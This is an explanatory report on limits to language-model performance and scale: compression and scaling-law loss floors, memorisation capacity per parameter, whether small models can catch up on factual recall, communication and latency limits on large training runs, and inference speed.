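*Know Your Limits* (Badger and Neligeorge, 2025) reports compression in bits per byte, where a byte is usually one character of English and takes 8 bits uncompressed. The common program gzip compresses Wikipedia text to 2.58 bits per byte, and a modest transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, compresses it to 0.85. On a harder collection of excerpts, the large models Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3 reach 0.54 and 0.55, about a fifteenth of the original size. Yuan and colleagues report that language models have also compressed images and sound recordings, converted into text-like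 symbols, better than the standard PNG and FLAC formats.

### The floor on prediction error

As developers add parameters and data, the loss falls along a fairly predictable curve:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs. The formula is known as the Chinchilla scaling law, after a model that DeepMind trained in 2022. A/N^α is the loss added by having too small a model, and B/D^β is the loss added by having too little data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow, leaving E, the entropy of the next token given everything before it. For example, if a novel reads "Her favourite colour was" and the story has given no hint of the colour, even a perfect model can only assign probabilities to the possible colours.

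DeepMind's fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, in units of 1.44 bits per token. For Chinchilla itself, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

so the floor already accounted for nearly nine tenths of the loss in 2022. Ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data would bring it down only to 1.81. But it is hard to locate a floor from a curve that hasn't reached it. When researchers at Epoch AI reconstructed DeepMind's data in 2024 and fitted it again, they got an E of 1.82, which would leave only half as much room for improvement.

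Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives a slightly different law from theory. The floor is the same conditional entropy, but only the larger of the other two terms counts, so more data does not improve a model that is too small. The law reduces to the usual sum when a developer keeps the two terms in balance.

### The entropy of English

E depends on how much of the text the reader has already seen, so it isn't a fixed property of a language. Shannon estimated the entropy of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a passage, and thought it levelled off after about 100 characters of context. Wolfgang Hilberg later argued that the same results fitted a curve that keeps falling, in proportion to 1/√N after N characters. On that curve, a text 100 times as long would contain only ten times as much information, and the entropy per character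 would eventually approach zero.

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2026), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, played Shannon's game with four language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters instead of people. They measured the average code length for the next token after contexts of up to about 10,000 characters. On ordinary web text, the code length was still falling at the longest contexts for all four models, and the results for three of them agreed almost perfectly beyond 1,000 characters. The decline was much slower than Hilberg's curve. About half of it came from a growing share of tokens becoming nearly certain as the text went on, and the other half from the rest becoming a little easier to guess.

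Wikipedia articles also kept getting more predictable, but poetry needed more bits per character and seemed to level off. Scheibner and colleagues can't tell how much of such differences comes from the writing itself and how much from what the models had seen in training. The web text came from a public collection, so the models may have memorised some of it. The researchers also did a check that doesn't depend on any model. They counted pairs of characters in the web text directly and found a slight but real correlation between characters thousands of places apart.

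A code length is only an upper bound on the entropy, and a better predictor might produce a shorter code. So nobody knows the true entropy rate of English, or whether it stays above zero for very long texts. In the one model that the team trained itself, predictions from short contexts soon reached nearly their final quality, while those from long contexts improved much more slowly. As training continues, the model may therefore be increasingly learning structure that spans whole documents.

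### Why a floor on error need not be a ceiling on capability

A model can go from usually wrong to usually right while its loss hardly changes, because the loss is an average over every token and few tokens reveal ability. Much of what makes text unpredictable is unimportant, such as which of two synonyms a writer prefers. Suppose a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem ends with a one-token answer, to which a weak model gives a probability of 10 percent and a strong model 90 percent. The strong model's loss on that token is lower by log₂ 9, or 3.2 bits. Averaged over the whole solution, the difference is about 0.003 bits per token, compared with DeepMind's estimated floor of 2.4 bits.

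Majumdar separates the two ideas by defining a reliability ceiling,

R* = I(X;Y) / H(Y)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the correct output Y before anyone has seen the input X, and I(X;Y) is the part of it that the input removes. For a formal proof or a fully specified program, R* is 1. Many different programs do the same job, and no model could predict which of them a particular programmer would write, but any of them will pass the tests. A medical diagnosis may have a lower ceiling if the input omits a test result, and supplying the result raises it. In creative writing part of the gap is permanent, because readers disagree about what is good.

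Benchmark scores are loosely consistent with this. Majumdar looked at tests that no longer separated the leading models. The best scores in mathematics were close to perfect, while most of the best scores in writing were well below the maximum. This is suggestive at best, since a writing test may use a scale on which nobody gets full marks.

Developers now also train models by letting them attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever works, so the score measures success at the task rather than imitation of people. Even predicting text can take more skill than writing it did. A scientist copies a measurement from an instrument, but a model that predicts it from the rest of the paper has to understand the experiment.

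A model can push the loss on its training text below the entropy only by memorising the text. Badger and Neligeorge prove that this makes its predictions on new text worse. Memorising also uses up space in the parameters, which is the other limit.

### How many bits a parameter can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this space by training small models on random data. Each training sequence had 64 tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Random tokens follow no pattern, so a model can predict them only if it has stored them. The researchers therefore calculated how many bits a model had stored by subtracting the number of bits still needed to encode the data using the trained model from the data's known entropy.

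The models stored small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the amount they stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored at most about 25 million bits, or some 36,000 sequences. Across the models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no data.

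*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) had earlier found that models could store about 2 bits per parameter when trained on material closer to real knowledge. The models read biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. The wording varied, so the models had to learn the facts instead of the sentences. They stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact about 1,000 times, but only 1 bit per parameter after seeing it 100 times. Too little training makes a model's capacity look smaller than it is, as *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) also points out.

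Poor data also wastes a model's capacity. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, the capacity for useful facts seen 100 times in training fell twentyfold. Adding a marker before the useful text, similar to a website's name on its pages, reduced the loss to twofold.

The figures of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter don't apply to every model. Song and Ye (2026) found only 0.785 bits per parameter when small transformers memorised random answers to arithmetic questions (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*). The one hard limit is the number of bits used to store each parameter, so an 8-bit parameter can't hold more than 8 bits of information.

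### What a trillion parameters can store

Leaving out the names, each invented biography contains about 47.6 bits, according to *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which reuses the test. This gives a convenient unit for a model with a trillion parameters:

| Material stored | Bits per parameter | Total capacity | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random data | 3.6 | 450 gigabytes | not applicable |
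| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 gigabytes | 42 billion |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 125 gigabytes | 21 billion |
| Facts seen 1,000 times, parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 | 88 gigabytes | 15 billion |

Forty-two billion biographies is about five for every person alive. By the same measure, Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold all the knowledge in the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. These are large extrapolations, since the largest model in the random-data measurements had 20 million parameters, and a trillion-parameter model would be 50,000 times larger.

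A trillion parameters are still far too few to hold the training text word for word. DeepSeek V3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 4.5 characters per token and 0.54 bits per character, that text compresses to about 36 trillion bits, ten times what a trillion parameters could store at 3.6 bits each. A model has to discard most of the detail and keep what recurs. Morris and colleagues saw this in models trained on real text, which memorised individual passages until they reached capacity and only then began to do better on text they hadn't seen. A likely reason is that a pattern shared by many passages takes less room than the passages themselves.

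Filling the space with facts would also take an enormous amount of training. If a biography runs to 70 tokens, showing a model 42 billion of them 1,000 times each takes about 3 quadrillion tokens, 200 times DeepSeek V3's training set. With 100 encounters instead of 1,000, the model would store half as many facts and need a twentieth of the training. Text that mentions rare facts may well run out before the space to store them does.

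### The Densing Law and its test on facts

If each parameter can hold only so much, small models shouldn't be able to catch up with large ones indefinitely. Yet they have been catching up fast. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its test scores. To estimate this, the researchers trained a family of small reference models, the largest with 0.8 billion parameters, and extrapolated how scores rise with size. They rated 29 openly available models on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density on record doubled about every 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model about four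 months after the Mistral model came out. The journal version, published in November 2025, covers 51 models up to April of that year and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

At that rate, density grows a thousandfold in three years. This can't go on for long, because 33 halvings would reduce a 7-billion-parameter model to a single parameter, and at 3.5 months each they would take less than ten years.

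In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested whether the law holds for facts. Li, the chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity, such as when a minor museum or sports club was founded, or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Li then dropped questions with ambiguous or wrong answers, which left 1,311. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose very regularly with size, by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase.

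To look for progress over time, Li fitted an equation to 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026:

accuracy = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀ N + β₂ × months

Here β₂ is the monthly gain among models of equal size. The fit gave a β₁ of 0.149. If density doubled every 3.5 months, each month would be worth as much as multiplying N by 2^(1/3.5), and β₂ would be 0.149 × 0.301/3.5, or about +0.0129. The measured value was +0.0013, with a 95 percent range from −0.0004 to +0.0033. In other words, the Densing Law predicts a gain of 15 percentage points a year and Li found at most 4. Similar fits to other tests show where the progress went:

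| Test | What it asks for | Models | Gain per month at equal size, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level scientific reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
| Li's questions | Obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual answers | 10 | 0.03 |

#### How well the result holds up

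The first version of Li's paper, released in April 2026, drew attention on social media by estimating that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, repeated the analysis and found that the scoring code didn't match the paper and that about a tenth of the questions were faulty. Correcting both problems reduced the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, though they don't trust that number either. Li replied that AI agents had produced the paper in about four days and that it had been released too early. The revised version gives only wide ranges for the sizes of closed models.

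The finding about facts still held in the April version, where the monthly gain was −0.0010 against a predicted +0.0117. Sturb and LawrenceC refitted it allowing separately for differences between developers and between model families, excluding the models that had set the difficulty grades, and using both scoring rules. The gain stayed within 0.004 of zero every time.

Refusals could hide a real gain, because newer models often decline to answer when unsure and the revised scoring counts a refusal as ignorance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51 percent where the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73, largely because it refused 85 percent of the questions in one of the harder grades. But the April version, which deducted points for wrong answers and so favoured cautious models over ones that guess, showed no gain either.

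The top of Li's range corresponds to a doubling time of about 14 months. The test therefore rules out a doubling time near 3.5 months for facts, but not a slow improvement, so "no gain" is slightly too strong.

It also doesn't refute the Densing Law, which was never meant to cover the recall of obscure facts. Sturb and LawrenceC have other doubts about the law. Its reference models are tiny, and developers have been using more and more computation to train small models, which could raise density without better methods.

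### Why skills compress and arbitrary facts do not

A table of all the sums of two six-digit numbers would have 810 billion entries, but a model doesn't need the table if it learns the rule for adding, which takes a few lines and covers every entry. Reasoning, grammar and programming consist largely of such reusable procedures, and with better training, a model can learn more compact versions of them.

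No rule predicts the year a particular museum opened. Background knowledge narrows it down, perhaps to the 500 or so years since 1500, but specifying one of those years still takes about 9 bits, or four to five parameters at 2 bits per parameter. Better training can't reduce this, for the same reason that no code can compress data below its entropy. It can only free up capacity by storing skills more compactly.

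In experiments that show both memorising and rule-finding, Song and Ye trained small transformers on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock face. With 113 numbers on the clock, memorising the answers in the training set one by one would take about 43,000 bits. Some models were slightly too small for that, judging by the measured capacity, but still got nearly all the answers right, including those they had never seen, so they must have found a rule. Training found a description shorter than the list of answers but far from the shortest possible, since these models weren't much smaller than a memorising model would have to be, and a programmer could write the rule in a line or two.

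Nobody knows how far a model's skills could be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it, and mathematicians have proved that no general method can compute it. This is partly why the limits to software efficiency are uncertain.

Most expertise mixes the two. A doctor reasons about symptoms but also has to know thousands of drug names and doses. Whether a model learns a fact depends on how often the training text states it, not just on how famous its subject is. In Li's results, models identified well-known places and institutions by name 73 percent of the time but gave their founding years only 47 percent of the time, probably because most texts that mention a famous bridge don't say when it opened. Letting a model reason before answering raised scores by about two points on average but didn't help on the most obscure questions.

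### Moving facts out of the model

A model doesn't have to remember a fact that it can look up. In retrieval, a program searches a database or the web and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. In Majumdar's terms, this raises the reliability ceiling because it adds information the input lacked. Retrieval can also keep a model up to date without retraining.

Storing information outside a model is far cheaper than storing it in the model's parameters. A trillion parameters at 8 bits each take up a terabyte, which fills the memory of 13 H100s, about $390,000 worth of chips at 2023 prices. An ordinary solid-state drive of the same capacity costs a few hundred dollars and can hold text word for word.

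Each search adds computation and time. Suppose a model applies 50 billion parameters to each token, at two FLOP per parameter, and a search adds 2,000 tokens to its input. Reading them takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, a hundred times the computation of a 20-token answer from memory. That is about 70 joules at an H100's rated 8-bit efficiency, and would be several times more at the 20 percent utilisation common in practice. A 10-watt light bulb uses even the higher amount in well under a minute, but the energy adds up across billions of questions a day. Delays also add up when each search depends on the last. If a search takes half a second, a question that needs ten in a row takes five seconds longer.

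Mixture-of-experts models lie between the two. They divide much of their network into parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. In the tests by Allen-Zhu and Li, models with 32 experts used under 9 percent of their parameters per token but stored only about a quarter less information than ordinary models of the same total size. Li likewise found that the total number of parameters predicted factual scores better than the number used per token. Developers can therefore add room for facts with little extra arithmetic, but they still have to pay for the memory. According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), such models also tend to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others poorly trained.

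Another approach attaches a separate memory to a trained model. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) trains memory modules on Wikipedia and connects them to existing models of 7 and 8 billion parameters without changing those models. *Long-Tail Knowledge* warns that explicit memories of this general kind are often slow to respond and can become inconsistent with the main network as its parameters change.

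Looking things up also works only if the model has enough information to choose what to search for. A chemist who remembers two compounds may happen to notice that they share an unusual structure, but a model that has stored neither would need some hint of the connection before it had a reason to search for it.

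## How large a training run does the speed of data transfer permit?

The largest training runs take so much computation that developers spread them over 100,000 chips or more. The chips have to exchange results before every adjustment to the model, which takes time. With the hardware and training methods of 2024, these exchanges would begin to waste a lot of chip time in three-month runs of about 10²⁸ FLOP, and no number of chips could complete a three-month run much above 10³¹ FLOP. The largest known run, Grok 4's, is well below both figures. Both depend mainly on how many tokens a model can usefully process between adjustments, which researchers have measured only in fairly small models.

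### Why training needs constant communication

A language model processes text in a series of layers, often around 100, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which text goes through the layers in order and the model makes its predictions. In the backward pass, the chips go through the layers in reverse and calculate the gradient, a list of numbers that show how a small change in each parameter would affect the error in those predictions. The training program then uses the gradient to update the parameters and starts again with new text.

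The model's parameters are updated after each batch of text, which is typically millions of tokens. Chips can split the tokens of a batch between them, but adding chips doesn't shorten the sequence of batches or the sequence of layers. Each batch requires the parameters as updated after the previous batch, and each layer works on the output of the layer before it.

### Four ways to divide the work

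Data parallelism gives each group of chips a full copy of the model and a different share of the batch. Before each update, the groups add up their gradients so every copy changes in the same way. Each copy has to receive about two numbers per parameter per update, however many copies there are.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer across chips, with each chip holding one rectangular block of parameters. Each chip computes only a partial result, so the chips must combine their results several times in every layer.

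Pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips, like stations on an assembly line. Each chip passes on only its output, perhaps 10,000 numbers per token, but later chips are idle until the first tokens arrive. With p chips and a batch split into m pieces, each chip is idle for a fraction (p − 1)/(p − 1 + m) of the time. For eight chips, that is 88 percent if the batch goes through whole and 18 percent if it is split into 32 pieces. A newer schedule removes the idle time by postponing part of the gradient calculation, provided there are about twice as many pieces as chips.

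Expert parallelism works only for mixture-of-experts models. Different chips hold different experts, and the numbers representing each token travel to the chip that holds the expert selected for that token.

*Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) gives formulas for the traffic that each method creates. The table shows their results for a model with 100 layers and 120 billion parameters, split eight ways, with batches of 4 million tokens. The expert row is for a model of the same depth and width with eight experts in each layer.

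| Method | What a group of chips holds | What it sends | Numbers sent per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | Some of the layers | Layer outputs, between stations | 0.7 trillion |
| Data | A full copy of the model | Gradients, once per update | 1.7 trillion |
| Expert | Some experts in every layer | Layer outputs, after every layer | 8.5 trillion |
| Tensor | Part of every matrix | Partial results, several times per layer | 138 trillion |

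Large training runs combine methods of parallelism, because the traffic from any one method grows with the number of ways it splits the work. Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a single server or rack, where the links are fastest.

### How large a batch is useful?

The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the best direction in which to adjust the model. A larger batch improves the estimate, but beyond some point the extra accuracy makes little difference to the update, just as polling more people eventually stops changing a poll's conclusion. So developers can't make delays unimportant just by processing the whole training text in a few enormous updates.

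Researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018 that the improvement from one update is roughly

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B/b)

where b is the batch size, ΔL_max is the improvement from an infinitely large batch, and B is the critical batch size. A batch of B/10 tokens achieves 9 percent of the maximum, a batch of B tokens 50 percent, and a batch of 10B tokens 91 percent. Below the critical size, ten times as much text per update gives more than five times the progress. Above it, ten times as much text gives less than twice the progress.

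Early in training, a small sample of text is enough to reveal a model's errors, but as the model improves, its remaining errors take more text to detect. The critical batch size should therefore rise during training. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) measured it directly in models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off, in much the same way for both models. Starting with small batches and enlarging them as the critical size rose let the smaller model train with 43 percent fewer updates and end up slightly better.

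Longer runs also seem to tolerate larger batches. *Power Lines* (2025) describes earlier measurements in which the critical size grew with the number of training tokens D as

B = 22.91 × D^0.47

The formula gives a batch size of about 36 million tokens for a run on 15 trillion tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) used it to choose batch sizes for runs of up to 152 billion tokens, staying at least 20 percent below the formula's result to be safe. The formula is based on measurements from a model with only 302 million parameters, about a thousandth the size of today's large models. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) also notes that the growth in batch size comes mostly from the amount of training text.

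### The latency wall for a 90-day run

Together, the duration of a run, the minimum time per update and the critical batch size cap the number of tokens that a model can train on. If the run lasts t seconds, each update takes at least τ seconds and each batch has b tokens, then

D = b × t/τ

Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. With r training tokens per parameter, the largest possible run is therefore

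C = 6D²/r

The Chinchilla research found that about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of a fixed amount of computation.

To estimate τ, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph timed matrix multiplications on Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100. However small the matrices, each multiplication took at least 4.5 microseconds. Allowing as much again for passing the result between chips gives 9 microseconds. Each layer needs two multiplications in sequence on the way forward and two on the way back. For a 90-day run with 100 layers and batches of 4 million tokens, the calculation is:

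- **Time per update:** 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds
- **Updates in 90 days:** 7.8 million seconds ÷ 0.0036 seconds = 2.2 billion
- **Training tokens:** 2.2 billion × 4 million = 8.6 × 10¹⁵
- **Parameters:** 8.6 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 20 = 430 trillion
- **Training compute:** 6 × 430 trillion × 8.6 × 10¹⁵ = 2.2 × 10³¹ FLOP

More chips wouldn't raise the limit, since every step in the calculation already takes the least possible time. The limit is proportional to the square of D, so doubling the batch size or the duration, or halving the delay, quadruples the limit. Any error in the assumptions grows in the same way, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider the result accurate only to within one or two orders of magnitude.

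In 2024, Epoch AI separately estimated the limit at 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP. The two estimates agree partly by luck. In one of Epoch's examples, batches are 15 times as large as in the other estimate and the run lasts nine months, but the model is several times deeper and each layer takes over three times as long. These differences nearly cancel, giving a limit of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

The delay of 9 microseconds is mostly due to engineering rather than the speed of light, which crosses two metres of optical fibre, about the height of a server rack, in a hundredth of a microsecond. But hardware like today's could probably cut the delay tenfold at most, because that would already bring it down to a few times the delay of reading a chip's own memory. A tenfold cut would raise the limit on the size of a training run a hundredfold.

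### Where efficiency falls first

Long before a run reaches the latency wall, its chips start to spend time waiting for data. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-adds in the time it takes to fetch one byte from memory. To avoid waiting, it has to reuse each byte many times, which requires large matrices, at least 900 by 900 if they are square. Dividing the work among more chips makes each chip's matrices smaller. Halving every dimension cuts a chip's arithmetic to an eighth but its data only to a quarter, so the chip needs twice as much data per FLOP. Data transfer between chips becomes a bottleneck for the same reason.

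Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that compares the possible ways of dividing a training run among a given number of chips and finds the fastest. It treats a model as a stack of matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in a real one. The baseline is a three-month run on Nvidia H100s, eight to a server. Fast NVLink connections join the chips within each server, and slower InfiniBand links join the servers. The model trains on 20 tokens per parameter, and the batch size grows with the sixth root of training compute, starting from 4 million tokens at the scale of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020.

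The number of chips needed grows in proportion to the size of the run up to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 7 × 10²⁸ for mixture-of-experts models. Beyond those sizes, each chip falls below 80 percent of the speed it could sustain on its own. In the simulation, chips never fail and tokens spread evenly among the experts, so a real run would probably lose efficiency at a smaller size.

Past this threshold, extra chips still help but less efficiently, with ten times as many chips doing about five times as much work while bandwidth is the bottleneck. The latency wall limits the size of a run of a given length, because extra chips add nothing once latency is the bottleneck.

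The simulator also shows how far better hardware would move the threshold for ordinary models:

| Hardware | Run size at which efficiency drops | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| H100 as sold | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 5-fold |
| NVLink speed between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 20-fold |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 2,500-fold |

Shorter delays and faster links together permit far larger training runs than either does alone, because once one bottleneck is removed, the other soon becomes the limit. Cost may limit training runs before either does, since a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices.

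### What has changed since 2024

Networks have improved in the way that helped in the simulations. Nvidia's GB200 racks connect 72 chips by NVLink instead of eight, which should provide part of the 20-fold gain. But each Blackwell chip does 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so its links have to deliver 2.5 times as much data to keep up. Shorter number formats don't help much, because they tend to speed up the arithmetic by as much as they shrink the data.

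Developers have also been training models for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, but suggests this trend could end around 2027. The latency wall is nine times as high for a nine-month run as for a three-month run. Much longer runs are unattractive because better methods and chips would arrive before they finished.

These limits depend most on the batch size. When Erdil and Schneider-Joseph replaced their cautious assumption with a faster-growing batch size reported by DeepSeek, the efficiency threshold rose from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The latency wall could then be as high as 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, which would take more energy than the world uses in a year. The formula that *Power Lines* describes falls between these two assumptions. If the number of layers also grows with model size, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect, the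 formula puts the latency wall for a 90-day run at about 2 × 10³⁴ FLOP, a thousand times higher than in the worked example.

That result requires batches of more than 3 billion tokens, far larger than any in the measurements. The levelling-off that *Critical Batch Size Revisited* found is a reason to doubt it, since batches might stop growing at some point. Developers also often train models on many more than 20 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to run. At 200 tokens per parameter, a run with the same number of tokens uses a tenth of the training compute, so the wall would be ten times lower unless batches grew to compensate.

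Grok 4's training run was 40 times smaller than the 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP threshold and about 45,000 times smaller than the wall in the worked example. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's release in July 2025, it will reach the threshold around the end of 2027 and the wall in early 2032. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* likewise predicted in 2024 that efficiency could start to suffer in about three years.

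Construction plans imply a similar date. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025) reports that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should be able to do over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs every month by the end of 2027. At about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, the total over three months would be about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The efficiency threshold is therefore close enough to affect the next generation of data centres, though their newer networks may already have changed it.

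### Training across distant sites

A developer who can't get enough power or chips in one place may want to spread a training run across several sites. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes about 5 microseconds per kilometre. A 4,000-kilometre link, roughly the distance from New York to Los Angeles, adds about 20 milliseconds each way, and no improvement in electronics can reduce this.

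The largest possible training run depends on how often the sites have to communicate. If two sites 4,000 kilometres apart used tensor parallelism, the 100-layer model in the worked example would need 400 exchanges between them per update, which would take at least 8 seconds. The largest possible 90-day run would then be about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than GPT-4's. With data parallelism, the sites swap gradients only once per update, so an update takes about 24 milliseconds and the limit is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a thousand times the size of Grok 4's run.

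The amount of data often limits a training run more than the distance it travels. Epoch AI considered a model with 16 trillion parameters, trained at data centres along an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre. A full exchange of gradients requires signals to go round the loop twice, which would take 110 milliseconds. Sending the gradients through a single top-end network switch of 2024 would take another 5 seconds, which would limit a 300-day run to about 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Unlike the speed of light, bandwidth can be increased by laying more fibre and adding switches. Epoch AI expected links between data centres to be 80 to 400 times faster by 2030, enough for runs of 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

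### Synchronising less often

Sites can also exchange data less often. In distributed low-communication training (DiLoCo), each site starts with the same copy of the model, makes many updates on its own share of the text, and then sends only the total change in its parameters. The method averages these changes and applies the result to a shared copy, with some momentum from previous rounds, and every site continues from that copy. If the sites synchronise after every 100 updates instead of after each one, they send a hundredth as much data. According to *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025), the method can tolerate delays of several seconds per synchronisation, so a 20-millisecond delay hardly matters.

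The copies may drift apart between synchronisations, which could make their average worse than a single model trained on all the text. In early experiments with up to eight copies, the averaged models predicted text as well as models trained in the ordinary way, but researchers had done little to test how well they performed actual tasks.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), a later paper from Google, provides much better evidence. It divided the chips into eight groups and the model into 24 parts. After each update, every group synchronised one part while training continued, which needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A model with 5 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with ordinary training, and 58.8 against 58.7 on image tests. A mixture-of-experts model scored 67.9 against 68.4 on text and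 55.1 against 54.9 on images. Differences this small could easily be noise, and models with up to 9 billion parameters showed no clear loss either.

Quality fell when the synchronisation was too loose. In a test with chips of different speeds, merging updates as soon as any group was ready cut the average text score from 54.4 to 51.4 and the image score from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for more groups restored the text score and nearly all of the image score, without leaving any chips idle.

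Loose synchronisation also reduces the training time lost when chips fail. With 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year, a failure occurs every 26 seconds. In simulations of such a cluster, ordinary training did useful work only 58 percent of the time, even when it could continue with fewer chips, compared with 88 percent for the eight separate groups.

The largest of these runs used about 3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly 17,000 times less than Grok 4's training run. Some evidence suggests that the method will work at larger scales. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites research in which DiLoCo improved relative to ordinary training as models grew, and sometimes beat it. *DiLoCoX* (2025) adapts the approach to models with over 100 billion parameters and reports a 357-fold speed-up compared with ordinary training on slow links. The speed-up is that large mostly because ordinary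 training performs so badly on such links. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets the copies agree only approximately, which keeps chips busier, but more disagreement can make training less stable.

Synchronising infrequently removes most of the delay between sites, which makes it easier to combine distant chips. Each site still has to work through its own layers and updates in order, so the latency wall within each site remains.

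Companies already train across more than one data centre. Transformer's news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) reports that Google did so for its first Gemini model, though the distances between the data centres are unknown. It also reports that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth over $10 billion to link its sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) describes how developers could use such links to split a 10-gigawatt run into ten one-gigawatt blocks. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a run of that size at a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres, but says developers will probably build single sites of several gigawatts first.

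## How fast can a running model produce its answer?

A trained model has to work through its layers in order, and it writes its answer one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. In spring 2026, commercial services typically sent each user about 30 to 60 tokens a second. Hardware now on sale or close to it could reach about 2,000 tokens a second, but 10,000 would probably require changes to the models. Speed is limited mainly by how quickly chips can read their memory, and then by the delay when they exchange results.

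### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

Inference has two stages. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the user's prompt. All the prompt's tokens are already available, so the chips can process them together and use each parameter thousands of times after fetching it once. The speed of this stage is usually limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic. The chips also store some intermediate results for every token in what is called the key-value cache, so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole prompt for each token it writes.

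In the second stage, called decode, the model writes its answer. For each new token, the chips read the model's parameters from memory again, along with the stored context. When serving only one request, they use each parameter for one multiplication and one addition. If parameters are 16 bits long, that is one operation per byte. Nvidia's B200 chip can do about 281 such operations in the time it takes to read a byte, according to *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025), so over 99 percent of its arithmetic capacity would be idle.

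The time for each step is roughly

t = max(t_arithmetic, t_data)

where t_arithmetic is the time the calculations take and t_data is the time needed to move the data. The formula takes the larger of the two and not their sum because a chip can fetch the parameters for one layer while it computes the previous one.

Chips' arithmetic speed has long grown faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the speed of 64-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

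### A trillion parameters on one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works through an example with Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. At four bits each, the parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The 72 chips in one of Nvidia's GB200 racks can together read 576 terabytes a second, so reading the whole model once takes

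500 GB ÷ 576 TB/s ≈ 0.87 milliseconds

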